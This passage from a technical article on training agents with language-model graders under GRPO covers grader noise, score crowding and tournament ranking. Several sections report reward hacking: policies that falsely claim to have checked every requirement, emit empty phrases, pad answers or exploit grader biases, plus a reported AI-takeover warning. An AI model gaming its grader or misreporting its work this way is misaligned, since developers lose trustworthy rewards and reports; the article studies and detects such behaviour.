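Developers who know the grader's error rates can correct its reward by subtracting FPR and dividing by J. This recovers the true reward on average, because the grader's average reward equals FPR + J × (the true reward). Under GRPO, this correction alone has no effect because it leaves the advantages unchanged, so *Noise-corrected GRPO* also adjusts for the effect of the errors on σ. Its corrections improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. They assume that errors depend only on whether the output is correct, and nobody has tested them against errors that the policy can learn to trigger.

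### How a rare false positive takes over

Suppose an agent sometimes ends a failed travel plan by confidently claiming that it has checked every requirement, and the grader always accepts these plans. At first, they make up 1% of attempts. Another 5% are real successes, and the grader accepts 90% of them. The remaining 94% are ordinary failures, and the grader accepts 10% of them.

The average reward is then 0.15. Ordinary failures receive 0.10, slightly below average, so training makes them rarer. Real successes receive 0.90 and become more common, but false assurances receive 1.00, so they increase even faster. As they increase, they appear in more groups and are rewarded more often, which makes them more common still.

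The next table shows this process under a simple rule, in which each kind of attempt grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its average reward minus the overall average. Time is in arbitrary units. In Rad and colleagues' equations for GRPO, rare behaviours spread more slowly than they do under this rule.

| Time | Real successes | Ordinary failures | False assurances | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
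| 0 | 5% | 94% | 1% | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 48% | 37% | 14% | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 68% | 2% | 30% | 0.91 | −0.04 |
| 16 | 50% | under 1% | 50% | 0.95 | −0.10 |
| 30 | 20% | under 1% | 80% | 0.98 | −0.10 |

The reward rises throughout training, but the real success rate peaks at about 68% and then falls. A developer who watched only the reward would think the run was successful. The problem is harder to notice because the agent really does improve during the first part of training.

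J doesn't protect against this because it averages over all failures. Before training, nearly all failures are ordinary, so the grader accepts only 11% of them and J is 0.79. By time 8, most of the remaining failures contain the false assurance, and the grader accepts 94% of them. The formula still holds at each moment, since J turns negative just as the success rate starts to fall, but the J measured before training no longer describes the attempts the grader receives.

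The outcome also depends on the grader's false negatives. If the grader accepted every real success, both kinds of attempt would earn 1.00, so neither would have an advantage and their ratio would stay at five to one. The success rate would then level off at about 83%. Rejecting 10% of good plans is enough to make it decline instead.

In experiments on arithmetic tasks that Gupta and Joshi summarise, Egashira and colleagues changed a rule-based checker so that it also accepted wrong answers containing a chosen word. One word lowered the success rate from 85.6% to 0.6%, while another held it at 64.3%. When the checker accepted the word only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. The damage depended on how often the policy used the word before training and on how much extra reward the word earned.

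*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses similar reasoning to predict, before training, which weaknesses of a language-model grader a policy will find. It measures how often the policy writes each kind of empty or manipulative answer and how often the grader accepts it. If 4% of the policy's answers are of one kind and the grader accepts 10% of those, about one answer per training step gets an undeserved reward. For one grader, a version of Qwen3.8-27B, the expected number of undeserved rewards was below 0.17 per step, so the team didn't train a policy against it.

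### Policies that learned to satisfy the grader

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward without doing the task better. In the simplest cases, the policy finds a short text that the grader accepts by mistake. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which the grader, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference solution. The policy nevertheless stopped solving the problems and wrote only short phrases of the kind that normally introduce a solution, and the grader kept rewarding them. Gupta and Joshi report that a single phrase eventually made up 94.26% of the policy's outputs.

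Retraining the grader helps with this kind of failure. The same team trained new graders on answers that it had cut short and labelled as wrong, which reduced their acceptance of such phrases to 0.1%, but it tested them only on fixed sets of answers. In another experiment covered by the survey, Li, Wu and Liu tested a retrained grader during reinforcement learning. With the original grader, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Retraining the grader on texts that had fooled it cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen with the original grader across two datasets. But a new search found other texts that the retrained graders accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

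A grader that reasons before its verdict is harder to fool, but an agent can still learn to do it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against small graders and checked the results with a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. All the policies eventually earned very high rewards from the graders they trained against. When a policy trained against a 1.7-billion-parameter grader that gave no reasoning, its scores from gpt-oss-120b fell to a very low level, whereas training against a grader of the same size that reasoned led to a higher peak and a smaller fall.

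Other policies keep producing sensible text that is worse than its score suggests. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran FactGRPO, a method whose reward counts how many claims in an answer are supported by the evidence. In both the original run and the rerun, the policy learned to add true but irrelevant claims. Answers could get worse even when the grader judged every claim correctly, because the reward gave little weight to relevance.

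*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates a grader's mistakes from the rubric's omissions. Gupta and Joshi report that with a weak grader on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer didn't really meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong grader, yet the policy trained with it still seemed to get worse overall. Leading models preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but similar models preferred the original's on 78.4% when they judged without it. People might have disagreed with these language-model judgments. Still, the reversal is too large to blame on a few misread criteria, and it suggests that the rubric left out much of what makes an answer good.

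These experiments used single answers rather than long trajectories. In a long task, an agent has more places to put persuasive but useless material, such as a false summary or a show of checking its work. A careful grader also has more evidence to test such claims against, so it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

### Changing the rubric during training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a weighted rubric pushes policies to make up for serious faults with small merits, as the over-budget trip plan did, because they can recover lost reward by meeting easy criteria. Its alternative is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

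Two other methods make the rubric itself harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step so that the policy can't rely on any particular one. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training, on the grounds that measures taken during training don't fix them.

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revises the whole reward system as the policy changes. Every five training steps, a language model examines the policy's recent answers and how they earned their scores. It diagnoses a weakness and proposes several changes to the criteria, how the grader scores them, or how the scores are combined. Software then scores the same recent answers with the current system and with each proposal. A proposal replaces the current system only if it corrects the targeted mistakes without worsening scores that were already sound.

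The team compared this method with other rubric-based methods by training a 4-billion-parameter model on writing and roleplay. The hacking rate is the share of outputs that matched patterns of reward hacking the researchers had defined in advance. They checked for these patterns without knowing which method had produced each output.

| Reward during training | Writing quality | Hacking rate, writing | Roleplay quality | Hacking rate, roleplay |
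|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| One fixed rubric for the task | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| A fixed rubric for each request | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| Criteria added in response to the policy's answers | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| *EvoRS* | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

Fixed rubrics nearly doubled the hacking rate on the writing task, although they also raised quality a little. On the roleplay task, they increased hacking and lowered quality. *EvoRS* was the only method in the table that reduced hacking and improved quality on both tasks, but in writing it scored only half a point higher in quality than the best fixed rubric.

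The timing of the revisions mattered as well as their content. When Li and colleagues took the final reward system from an *EvoRS* run and used it from the start of a new one, roleplay quality reached only 60.6, slightly below the starting model. A criterion that corrects a mistake appearing late in training may be of little use before the policy makes that mistake. Revising the criteria but not the scoring method gave 61.2. Three language models supplied the quality scores, so shared preferences could have influenced them. Li and colleagues haven't tested the method on agents that use tools.

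*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of screen-operating agents, describes a related defence in WebRL, which retrains its reward model on the policy's latest trajectories so that it learns from the kinds of attempt it will have to score. The survey still describes keeping graders reliable through long training as an open problem.

### Checking with a grader that training doesn't use

A developer can detect some reward hacking by grading the policy with a second model whose scores aren't used as rewards. *Rubric Dropout* tests the policy every 20 training steps on requests of a different kind from those in training. The training grader and a stronger grader from another model family both score the answers. If the training grader's score rises while the other's doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting the training grader. *Rubric Dropout* also counts the criteria that only the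 training grader marks as met, which helps show where the two graders disagree.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to a grader so that they could see when a policy began to exploit each one. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 training steps. An auditing agent without access to the grader's biases flagged all six affected runs. Real biases may be subtler than deliberately added ones, so this detection rate may not carry over to them.

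A second grader is useful only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. In the study of reasoning graders, some policies learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger grader the team had kept for checking. One such policy won 89.6% of its comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that uses language models to pick the better answer. Where a program can check at least some tasks, as in the phone experiment, its results are a safer test. For other tasks, people would have to read a sample of the attempts.

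### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported in November 2026. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

In experiments, policies have exploited graders that had reference answers, graders that reasoned and even graders that took no part in training. Reward hacking can also pass from one model to another. In a study included in Gupta and Joshi's survey, Khalifa and colleagues trained six models to imitate examples, only 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Developers often train agents by imitation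 first, so a few bad examples at that stage could lead to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

Hacking isn't inevitable, since only two of eight models in the same experiments learned to hack without the imitation stage. Many of the failures are also easy to notice. For example, anyone who reads the outputs will see if a policy writes empty answers. Most of the evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters that answer mathematics questions. None of it tests whether a model that games its grader would also deceive people or resist control elsewhere, as Christiano's larger claim would require.

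There is less evidence on leading models that use tools. Thaman (2026) tested 13 of them on agent tasks graded by scripts, and according to Gupta and Joshi, the share of attempts that exploited the grader ranged from zero to 22.3% across models. Closing loopholes in the test environment reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the agents' task completion rate.

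## When separate scores cannot tell similar attempts apart

A grader can become less useful during training even if the agent never learns to fool it. Early on, one plan for the Myrtle Beach trip might lack a return flight while another meets every requirement, and almost any grader will score them differently. Later, all eight plans in a group may stay within budget and use suitable hotels, differing only in how well the afternoons fit together. A pointwise grader may give all of them about 0.85.

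### How scores crowd together

As a policy improves, its attempts grow more alike, and their scores fall into a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The grader's random variation doesn't shrink, so the same plan might still get 0.84 on one reading and 0.87 on the next, which can hide real differences between attempts. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues call this discriminative collapse.

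The team measured this on a group of attempts at one example request. It graded each attempt once to see how much scores differed across the group, then graded each attempt repeatedly to see how much scores for the same attempt varied. The two spreads were comparable, though the team gives no figures and shows only this request.

This result may be worse than it sounds. As *Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, points out, the spread within a group already includes the grader's random variation. If the two sources of variation are independent, their variances add up:

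variance of the scores = d² + e²

Here d is the standard deviation of the real differences between attempts, meaning those that would remain after averaging many of the grader's scores for each attempt. The grader's random error has standard deviation e. If the standard deviation of the scores is about e, d must be close to zero.

*Thomson* uses this comparison as a check before training that takes little compute. Whenever developers change the grader's instructions, rubric or model, they can rescore a fixed sample of answers and see whether the differences between answers exceed the noise. The check can't show that the grader is right, because a grader that always scores longer answers higher would also be consistent.

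*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) considers how often noise gives an attempt an advantage with the wrong sign. For an attempt whose quality is one standard deviation above the group's average, the chance of a positive advantage is

P(right sign) = Φ(d / (e × √(1 − 1/G)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The table applies this to groups of eight and a grader with a random error of 0.03.

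| Real spread between attempts (d) | Share of score variance that is noise | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 26% | 96% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 86% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 64% |

The grader is equally precise in every row. Its scores become less informative only because the attempts become more alike.

Other teams have also seen rewards converge during training. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), rewards varied widely within groups of attempts by phone agents before training. Afterwards, they varied little within most groups, especially those whose average reward was close to the maximum. *RAGEN-2* (2026) reports a similar narrowing late in agent training, with each update carrying less information about the task.

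Training with pointwise scores also failed on ArenaRL's travel benchmark. The agent's average win rate against plans from strong commercial models was 16.4% after imitation and did not change after GRPO. This is consistent with discriminative collapse, but the agent still had much room to improve, since it lost about five out of six decided comparisons. If scores that were too close together were the cause, the attempts must have been similar without being excellent, perhaps because the agent had learned from the same kind of examples.

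### How a hundredth of a point drives a full update

When every attempt at a task succeeds, a perfect verifier gives them all the same reward, so learning from that task stops. A noisy grader still gives those attempts slightly different scores, and GRPO amplifies the differences.

| Group of four plans | Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different plans | 0.10, 0.50, 0.90, 0.50 | 0.283 | −1.41, 0, +1.41, 0 |
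| Similar plans | 0.84, 0.85, 0.86, 0.85 | 0.007 | −1.41, 0, +1.41, 0 |
| The same similar plans, graded again | 0.86, 0.85, 0.84, 0.85 | 0.007 | +1.41, 0, −1.41, 0 |

If the difference of a hundredth between the similar plans' scores is random, grading them again can reverse a full-sized update. The extreme case is a group of two, where, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference. The attempt with the higher score gets +1 and the other gets −1, however close their scores are.

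Like other random errors, these reversals mostly slow training, but a consistent preference can change what the agent learns. Suppose a grader adds 0.01 to the score of any plan that is longer than average. This hardly matters while real differences between plans are around 0.4, but once the plans are nearly equal, it can determine which one training encourages. Zhang and colleagues list a preference for length among the sources of error in their graders' scores.

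*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in training image generators and calls it "illusory advantage". When a reward model gives nearly identical scores to a group of images, the division magnifies the small gaps, and the generator over-optimises for them. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied agents that received frequent extra rewards for prediction, and found that the danger of such a reward depends on how much it varies within a group, not on how large it is. In every collapse the study attributed to the reward, the variation persisted and the agent could exploit the reward, but these two conditions together didn't always cause a collapse.

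### When scores are exactly equal

If the grader can answer only yes or no on each criterion, the scores are coarse, and two plans of different quality can easily get the same total.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures of how often separate scores fail to tell attempts apart. The tie rate is the share of pairs within a group that have identical rewards, averaged over all groups. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every reward is the same.

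In their example, six of eight answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and 15 of those pairs are tied, so the tie rate is 53.6%. The scores still vary, so the agent can learn from the group. Under GRPO, each answer that scored 0.8 gets an advantage of +0.47, the one that scored 0.6 gets −0.28, and the one that scored 0 gets −2.56. Training strongly discourages the worst answer but encourages all six tied answers equally, even if one is much better than the others.

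When every attempt in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from comparing them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical advice on reinforcement learning, warns that when advantages stay at zero, only the penalty for drifting from its starting point still influences the model, which can then collapse into repeating a single string. It recommends tracking the spread of rewards and the share of groups with no spread, because the loss, which developers usually watch, doesn't reveal the problem.

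### Do fewer ties produce a better model?

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this by training two small models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on medical and scientific questions. Either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B graded the answers during training. GPT-OSS-120B then scored the trained models on four test sets, giving 16 comparisons for each change in format.

In the reference format, the grader considers one criterion at a time, explains its assessment and then answers true or false. In this format, 26% to 38% of pairs were tied and 3% to 8% of groups were uniform. The table shows the results when the team changed one feature at a time. The counts for the two explanation formats come from the team's published results.

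| Change from the reference format | Tie rate | Trained model's test score |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | lower in 8 of 8 settings | higher in 10 of 16 comparisons |
| Explanation after the verdict | higher in 6 of 8 | higher in 12, lower in 2 |
| No explanation | higher in 6 of 8 | higher in 8, lower in 7 |
| All criteria in one reading | higher in 7 of 8 | higher in 6, lower in 10 |

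The first and last rows suggest that fewer ties help. With the stronger grader, ratings produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons, but with the weaker grader they did so in only three of eight.

The other two rows don't fit that explanation. When Qwen2.5-3B gave its verdict before its explanation, ties increased in all four settings, yet the trained models scored higher in all eight comparisons. The team suggests that a weak grader can write a faulty explanation and then follow it to the wrong verdict. In another setting, leaving out the explanation raised the tie rate from 34.8% to 69.4% and made 38.8% of the groups uniform. The model trained on those grades did just as well on both medical tests, differing by at most 0.002 on a 0-to-1 scale.

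The grader's accuracy was no better a guide to training results. The team compared GPT-OSS-20B's grades with those of three stronger models. In all four settings, it was less accurate with ratings than with true-or-false verdicts, although training on ratings usually produced the better model. The two accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, since a rating that is off by one point still counts as 90% right, while a true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong. Many of the differences in test scores are also no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The tie rate is therefore useful for spotting a grader that barely distinguishes between answers, but a modest reduction in ties is weak evidence that training will go better. None of these experiments involved agents on long tasks.

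### A grader that gives everyone full marks

Developers often add a grader's score to a reward from a program. If the grader gives every attempt in a group the same score c, and v_i is the program's reward for attempt i, then

(v_i + c) − mean(v_1 + c, …, v_G + c) = v_i − mean(v_1, …, v_G)

If the grader gives every attempt full marks, the constant reward cancels, which has the same effect as having no grader. Multiplying the rewards by a positive constant doesn't help, because it leaves their order unchanged.

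*Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a grader close to this extreme. The researchers trained a model to write reasoning that a second, frozen model used to write code. Half of the reward depended on whether the code passed its tests. The other half was a score for the quality of the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning raised the second model's success rate.

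When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored quality against a written rubric, it gave exactly 1.0 to 573 of 600 samples. At that rate, about 69% of groups of eight would have identical quality scores if the scores were independent. The system trained with these scores solved 51.5% of coding problems, slightly fewer than the 52.3% it solved when the reward came from the tests alone. Replacing the grader with a reward model trained to tell good reasoning from subtly damaged versions raised the result to 54.9%. The grader and the reward model's training labels used the same rubric, so good criteria aren't enough if the grader gives nearly every sample the top score.

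### Finer scales

A finer scale breaks ties, but it also lets GRPO magnify smaller differences, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. With eight attempts and rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5 in any group that has both rewards, so GRPO scales all such groups by similar amounts. With ratings in hundredths, the standard deviation can be a hundred times smaller.

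*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained models to recommend items and considered rewarding each recommendation by the share of people who had named it. If the only successful recommendation in a group had been named by one person out of 40, it would get the same advantage as one named by all 40. The paper describes this 40-fold amplification as a worst case. One training run with these fractional rewards broke down after about 850 steps, while another, with a different model and a control on length, trained normally. Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch, which covers many groups, avoids this amplification.

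### Averaging repeated grades

Averaging n independent readings divides the random error by √n. In the last row of the table on noise, nine readings would cut the error from 0.03 to 0.01 and raise the chance of getting the right sign from 64% to 86%. Reading eight trip-planning trajectories of average length nine times each would take about 740,000 tokens.

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, combined repeated scoring with task-specific criteria. This raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of graders, by up to 13.5 points, to 85.8%. Small models gained the most from repetition. They didn't train a policy on the improved scores.

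Averaging works only if the plans really differ in quality. If two plans are equally good, their averages over nine readings will still differ slightly, and GRPO will scale that difference up to the same size as before.

Different graders should share fewer errors than repeated readings by one grader, but averaging their scores may not be enough. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions and found that averaging several graders' scores did no better than using the best grader alone. Their method gave more weight to confident graders and left out answers on which the graders strongly disagreed, and it beat each grader used alone on both HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond. When attempts are similar, this method may leave out many of them.

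### Dropping the standard deviation

Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the similar plans in the earlier table would get advantages of at most 0.01, while the very different plans would get up to 0.40. Groups with nearly equal scores would therefore have little influence on training.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* by training an 8-billion-parameter model to follow instructions. Dropping the division raised its win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. It made little difference on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards. The instruction-following rewards came from a learned reward model, not a prompted grader, but they were also finely graded and noisy. The team concludes that the division helps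 when rewards are reliable and does harm when they are noisy and close together.

This change requires no extra computation and limits the damage from noise, but it can't improve the grader's judgment. An attempt with the wrong sign keeps it, and a real improvement worth 0.01 now has almost no effect on the agent. Selecting groups with a stronger signal, as *RAGEN-2* does, has a related limit, because a developer can't tell from the spread of scores alone whether it reflects real differences between attempts or noise from the grader. To learn from small improvements, the agent needs a grader that can detect them, which is why Zhang and colleagues have theirs compare attempts directly.

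## Ranking the attempts in a group

A grader that compares attempts at the same task only has to judge which is better, not whether one deserves a score of 0.84 or 0.86. This suits GRPO, which trains only on reward differences within a group.

### Why comparing can be easier than scoring

To score one Myrtle Beach plan on its own, a grader needs an estimate of how good a trip $1,400 can buy in mid-March. Without the information that flights are expensive that weekend, it may mark a plan down for a cheap hotel when the budget couldn't cover a better one. A grader that compares two plans side by side doesn't need this estimate, because the same prices apply to both.

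GRPO already removes any harshness or leniency that a grader applies equally to every plan. But when the grader scores plans separately, its standard can change from one plan to the next. It might deduct points for a 6 a.m. flight in one plan but not in another. It can more easily apply the same standard to both plans when it scores them together.

The scores don't need to mean the same thing on different tasks. A grader can give 0.9 both to the best plan for an easy request and to a much weaker plan that is the best attempt at a hard one. GRPO normalises scores within each group, so it never compares the two.

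Machine translation provides some direct evidence. In *GRRM* (2026), Yang, Cheng and colleagues had language models grade up to four translations of the same text, either one at a time or all together, and measured how often the models ordered a pair correctly. Human ratings determined the correct order in five of the test sets. A sixth set, full of idioms and slang, paired an expert's translation with a small model's. The table shows averages across the five human-rated sets.

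| Grader | Human-rated, separate | Human-rated, together | Idioms and slang, separate | Idioms and slang, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.2% | 66.4% | 51.3% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.6% | 64.9% | 47.2% | 81.8% |

Some of these large gains come from breaking ties rather than correcting mistakes. If a grader gives two translations the same score, the measure counts that as an error unless the human ratings are also tied. The team found that graders working separately often gave several translations top marks. In training, a tie is less harmful than a wrong order because it doesn't train the policy to favor either attempt over the other.

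Separate scoring can also do well when the scores are fine enough to avoid ties. The team trained two 7-billion-parameter graders. The first gave each translation a single number, and the second read the translations together and explained its ranking. On the human-rated sets, they were about equally accurate, at 62.8% and 62.5%. Reading the translations together helped only on the idioms and slang, where the second grader scored 73.9% and the first 58.8%.

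### One reading of the whole group

RULER, an open-source tool from OpenPipe, has a language model read every attempt in a group at once. Attempts at the same task usually begin with identical text, such as the agent's instructions, and RULER keeps only one copy of it. If 2,000 of the 10,300 tokens in an average trip-planning trajectory were the same in all eight attempts, the model would read about 68,000 tokens instead of about 82,000.

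The grader writes a short explanation for each attempt and scores it from 0 to 1 on how well it achieved the goal. In OpenPipe's example, a model has to tell a joke about computers. One about computers crashing at parties gets 0.9, a weaker pun gets 0.5, and a fact about the colour of the sky gets 0.1. RULER passes these scores unchanged to GRPO, which converts them to advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22.

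RULER comes with a general rubric and takes the goal from the agent's instructions, so developers don't have to write a rubric themselves. If the grader doesn't return scores for a group, OpenPipe recommends dropping the group from training. That avoids the fault Liu found on the airline benchmark, where software recorded ungraded conversations as failures.

OpenPipe recommends groups of four to eight and warns that very large groups can confuse the grader. Even eight may be too many for agents, because just four average trip-planning trajectories total about 41,000 tokens. Graders did badly on Plan-RewardBench at 32,000 tokens, although that result was based on few pairs.

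According to OpenPipe, models trained with RULER slightly outperformed models trained with hand-written reward functions on three of four tasks. This is weak evidence that RULER's rewards are better. If the two kinds of reward were equally good, RULER would still win at least three of four tasks 31% of the time. The result also depends on how much care went into the hand-written rewards, and it comes from the tool's developer. Still, OpenPipe estimates that RULER makes development two to three times faster, so matching a hand-written reward would be enough for many projects. The comparison doesn't show whether reading the attempts together helped, because it didn't include the same grader scoring them one at a time.

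### ArenaRL's tournament

ArenaRL, the method that Zhang and colleagues developed for travel planning and research reports, shows the grader only two attempts at a time. Each reading is much shorter than one of the whole group, but a group needs many readings. To limit their number, the method runs a knockout tournament:

1. The policy makes one attempt by always choosing its most probable next token. This attempt is the anchor. The policy makes the other G − 1 attempts with some randomness, so that they differ.
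2. The grader compares each of the other attempts with the anchor. It scores both attempts in the pair, then scores them again in the opposite order, and the method adds the two scores for each attempt.
3. These scores give every attempt a seed, from best to worst. The anchor's score is its average over all its comparisons.
4. The attempts enter a knockout bracket in which the first seed meets the last, the second meets the second-last, and so on. The winner of each comparison goes through to the next round.
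5. Attempts that last longer rank higher. Among attempts that lose in the same round, those with higher scores in their comparisons rank higher.

The rank then becomes a reward:

r_i = 1 − rank_i / (G − 1)

The winner has rank 0 and a reward of 1, and the lowest-ranked attempt has a reward of 0. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages in the usual way. The table shows one possible outcome for eight Myrtle Beach plans.

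| Seed | Result | Rank | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | wins the final | 0 | 1.00 | +1.53 |
| 1 | loses the final | 1 | 0.86 | +1.09 |
| 4 | loses in the semi-finals | 2 | 0.71 | +0.65 |
| 6 | loses in the semi-finals | 3 | 0.57 | +0.22 |
| 3 | loses in the first round | 4 | 0.43 | −0.22 |
| 5 | loses in the first round | 5 | 0.29 | −0.65 |
| 7 | loses in the first round | 6 | 0.14 | −1.09 |
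| 8 | loses in the first round | 7 | 0.00 | −1.53 |

The third seed lost only one comparison, to the sixth seed, but training now makes the model less likely to produce that plan. If that verdict was a mistake, no later round can correct it. Seeding makes the most damaging pairings rarer. In a random draw, the two best plans would meet in the first round one time in seven, and the loser could rank no higher than fifth.

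Ranking eight attempts takes 14 comparisons, seven for seeding and seven for the bracket, while comparing every pair takes 28. The difference grows with the size of the group, and 16 attempts need 30 comparisons instead of 120. The grader reads each pair twice, once in each order, so the 14 comparisons for a group of eight require 28 readings of two trajectories each. At the average length of a trip-planning trajectory, that is about 577,000 tokens, seven times as many as scoring each attempt once.

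### Five kinds of tournament

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with each of five tournament forms, using groups of eight attempts. The model had already learned from example trajectories. They tested the resulting agents on 250 travel requests in Chinese, such as planning a day in one city or comparing ways to make a journey. The win rate is the share of decided comparisons in which graders preferred an agent's work to that of strong commercial models.

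| Ranking method | Comparisons for eight attempts | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 0 | 16.4% |
| Comparison with the anchor only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (attempts with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination (two losses to go out), random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeded elimination did about as well as comparing every pair, with half as many comparisons. The differences between the better methods are too small to rank them with confidence, because a win rate of about 32% on 250 requests has a margin of error of roughly six points. The method with the fewest comparisons did surprisingly well, even though it compares the sampled attempts only with the anchor. It gained 11.4 points over imitation with seven comparisons, while comparing every pair gained 16.5 points with 28.

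Group size mattered at least as much as the kind of tournament. With seeded elimination, the win rate rose from 20.8% for groups of two to 32.5% for groups of eight and 41.8% for groups of 16. A larger group is more likely to contain an unusually good attempt for the agent to learn from.

### What produced ArenaRL's gains

The main results use groups of 16 attempts for travel tasks and 8 for research reports. GRPO and GSPO, a related training method, used the same grading model, but it scored each attempt separately.

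| Agent | Travel win rate | Research win rate, valid answers only | Valid research answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% |
| GRPO, separate scores | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% |
| GSPO, separate scores | 17.2% | 25.2% | 21% |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extra training | 31.6% | 19.1% | 89% |

The research win rates leave out requests for which the agent never produced a valid answer, often because it ran out of context (the amount of text it can handle at once). GRPO's 25.2% therefore covers only 17 of the 100 test requests. If a missing answer counts as a loss, the win rates are about 5% after imitation, 4% after GRPO and 64% after ArenaRL, so training with separate scores didn't help.

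Ranking can't be credited with the whole difference, because the graders received different material. ArenaRL's grader received the agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as its answer, while the grader for GRPO and GSPO received only the answer. In the travel rubric, the tool calls make up 60% of the combined score and the itinerary 40%. The final test also graded both, so ArenaRL trained its agent on everything the test measured, while GRPO and GSPO trained theirs only on the itinerary.

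The research results allow a partial check of this. Three of the test's seven criteria concern the process, such as whether the searches covered the question, and four concern the answer. ArenaRL led GRPO by about 42 points on the process criteria and about 37 on the answer criteria, so its advantage extended beyond the process, which GRPO's grader wasn't given. Using a grader that reads the process may still have helped on both, since an agent that learns to search better should also write better reports.

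ArenaRL also did far more grading. In a group of 16, the grader reads a pair of attempts 60 times, so it reads each attempt 7.5 times on average, whereas each separate score came from a single reading. Averaging seven or eight separate scores per attempt would have reduced their random error by almost two-thirds. Some of ArenaRL's gain may therefore come from the extra grading. A fairer baseline would have scored whole trajectories separately, several times each.

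Two language models, Qwen3-Max and Claude Sonnet 4, also graded the tests. ArenaRL had used Qwen3-Max as its grader in training, and the reported win rate is the average of the two graders' results, so a preference that the agent learned from Qwen3-Max could have raised it. Zhang and colleagues found that the test verdicts agreed with people's 73.9% of the time and took this as a sign that the agent hadn't merely learned one grader's preferences. With that level of agreement, a 25-point lead is probably real, but its true size is uncertain.

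Another weakness of the travel task is that a language model simulates the results of flight and train searches, so two attempts can make the same search and get different fares. A plan might then win its comparison because its simulated prices happened to be lower. Comparing attempts cancels only the difficulties they share, so it doesn't correct for these price differences.

The method did help on tasks with different tests. On three public writing benchmarks, whose graders score the quality of the text, ArenaRL averaged 80.3, compared with 73.6 for GRPO and 72.2 for imitation alone. On real travel-planning requests from Amap, a Chinese map service, the company's main business metric rose from 69% to 80%. Without a GRPO result for the Amap requests, we can't tell whether ranking caused that improvement.

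### Changing only the reward

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Tournament-GRPO*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent to answer research questions and varied only how the grader's judgments became rewards, keeping the training data, grading model and group size of eight the same for every method. The agent could search the web and open pages, but it had at most eight turns, so the tasks were short.

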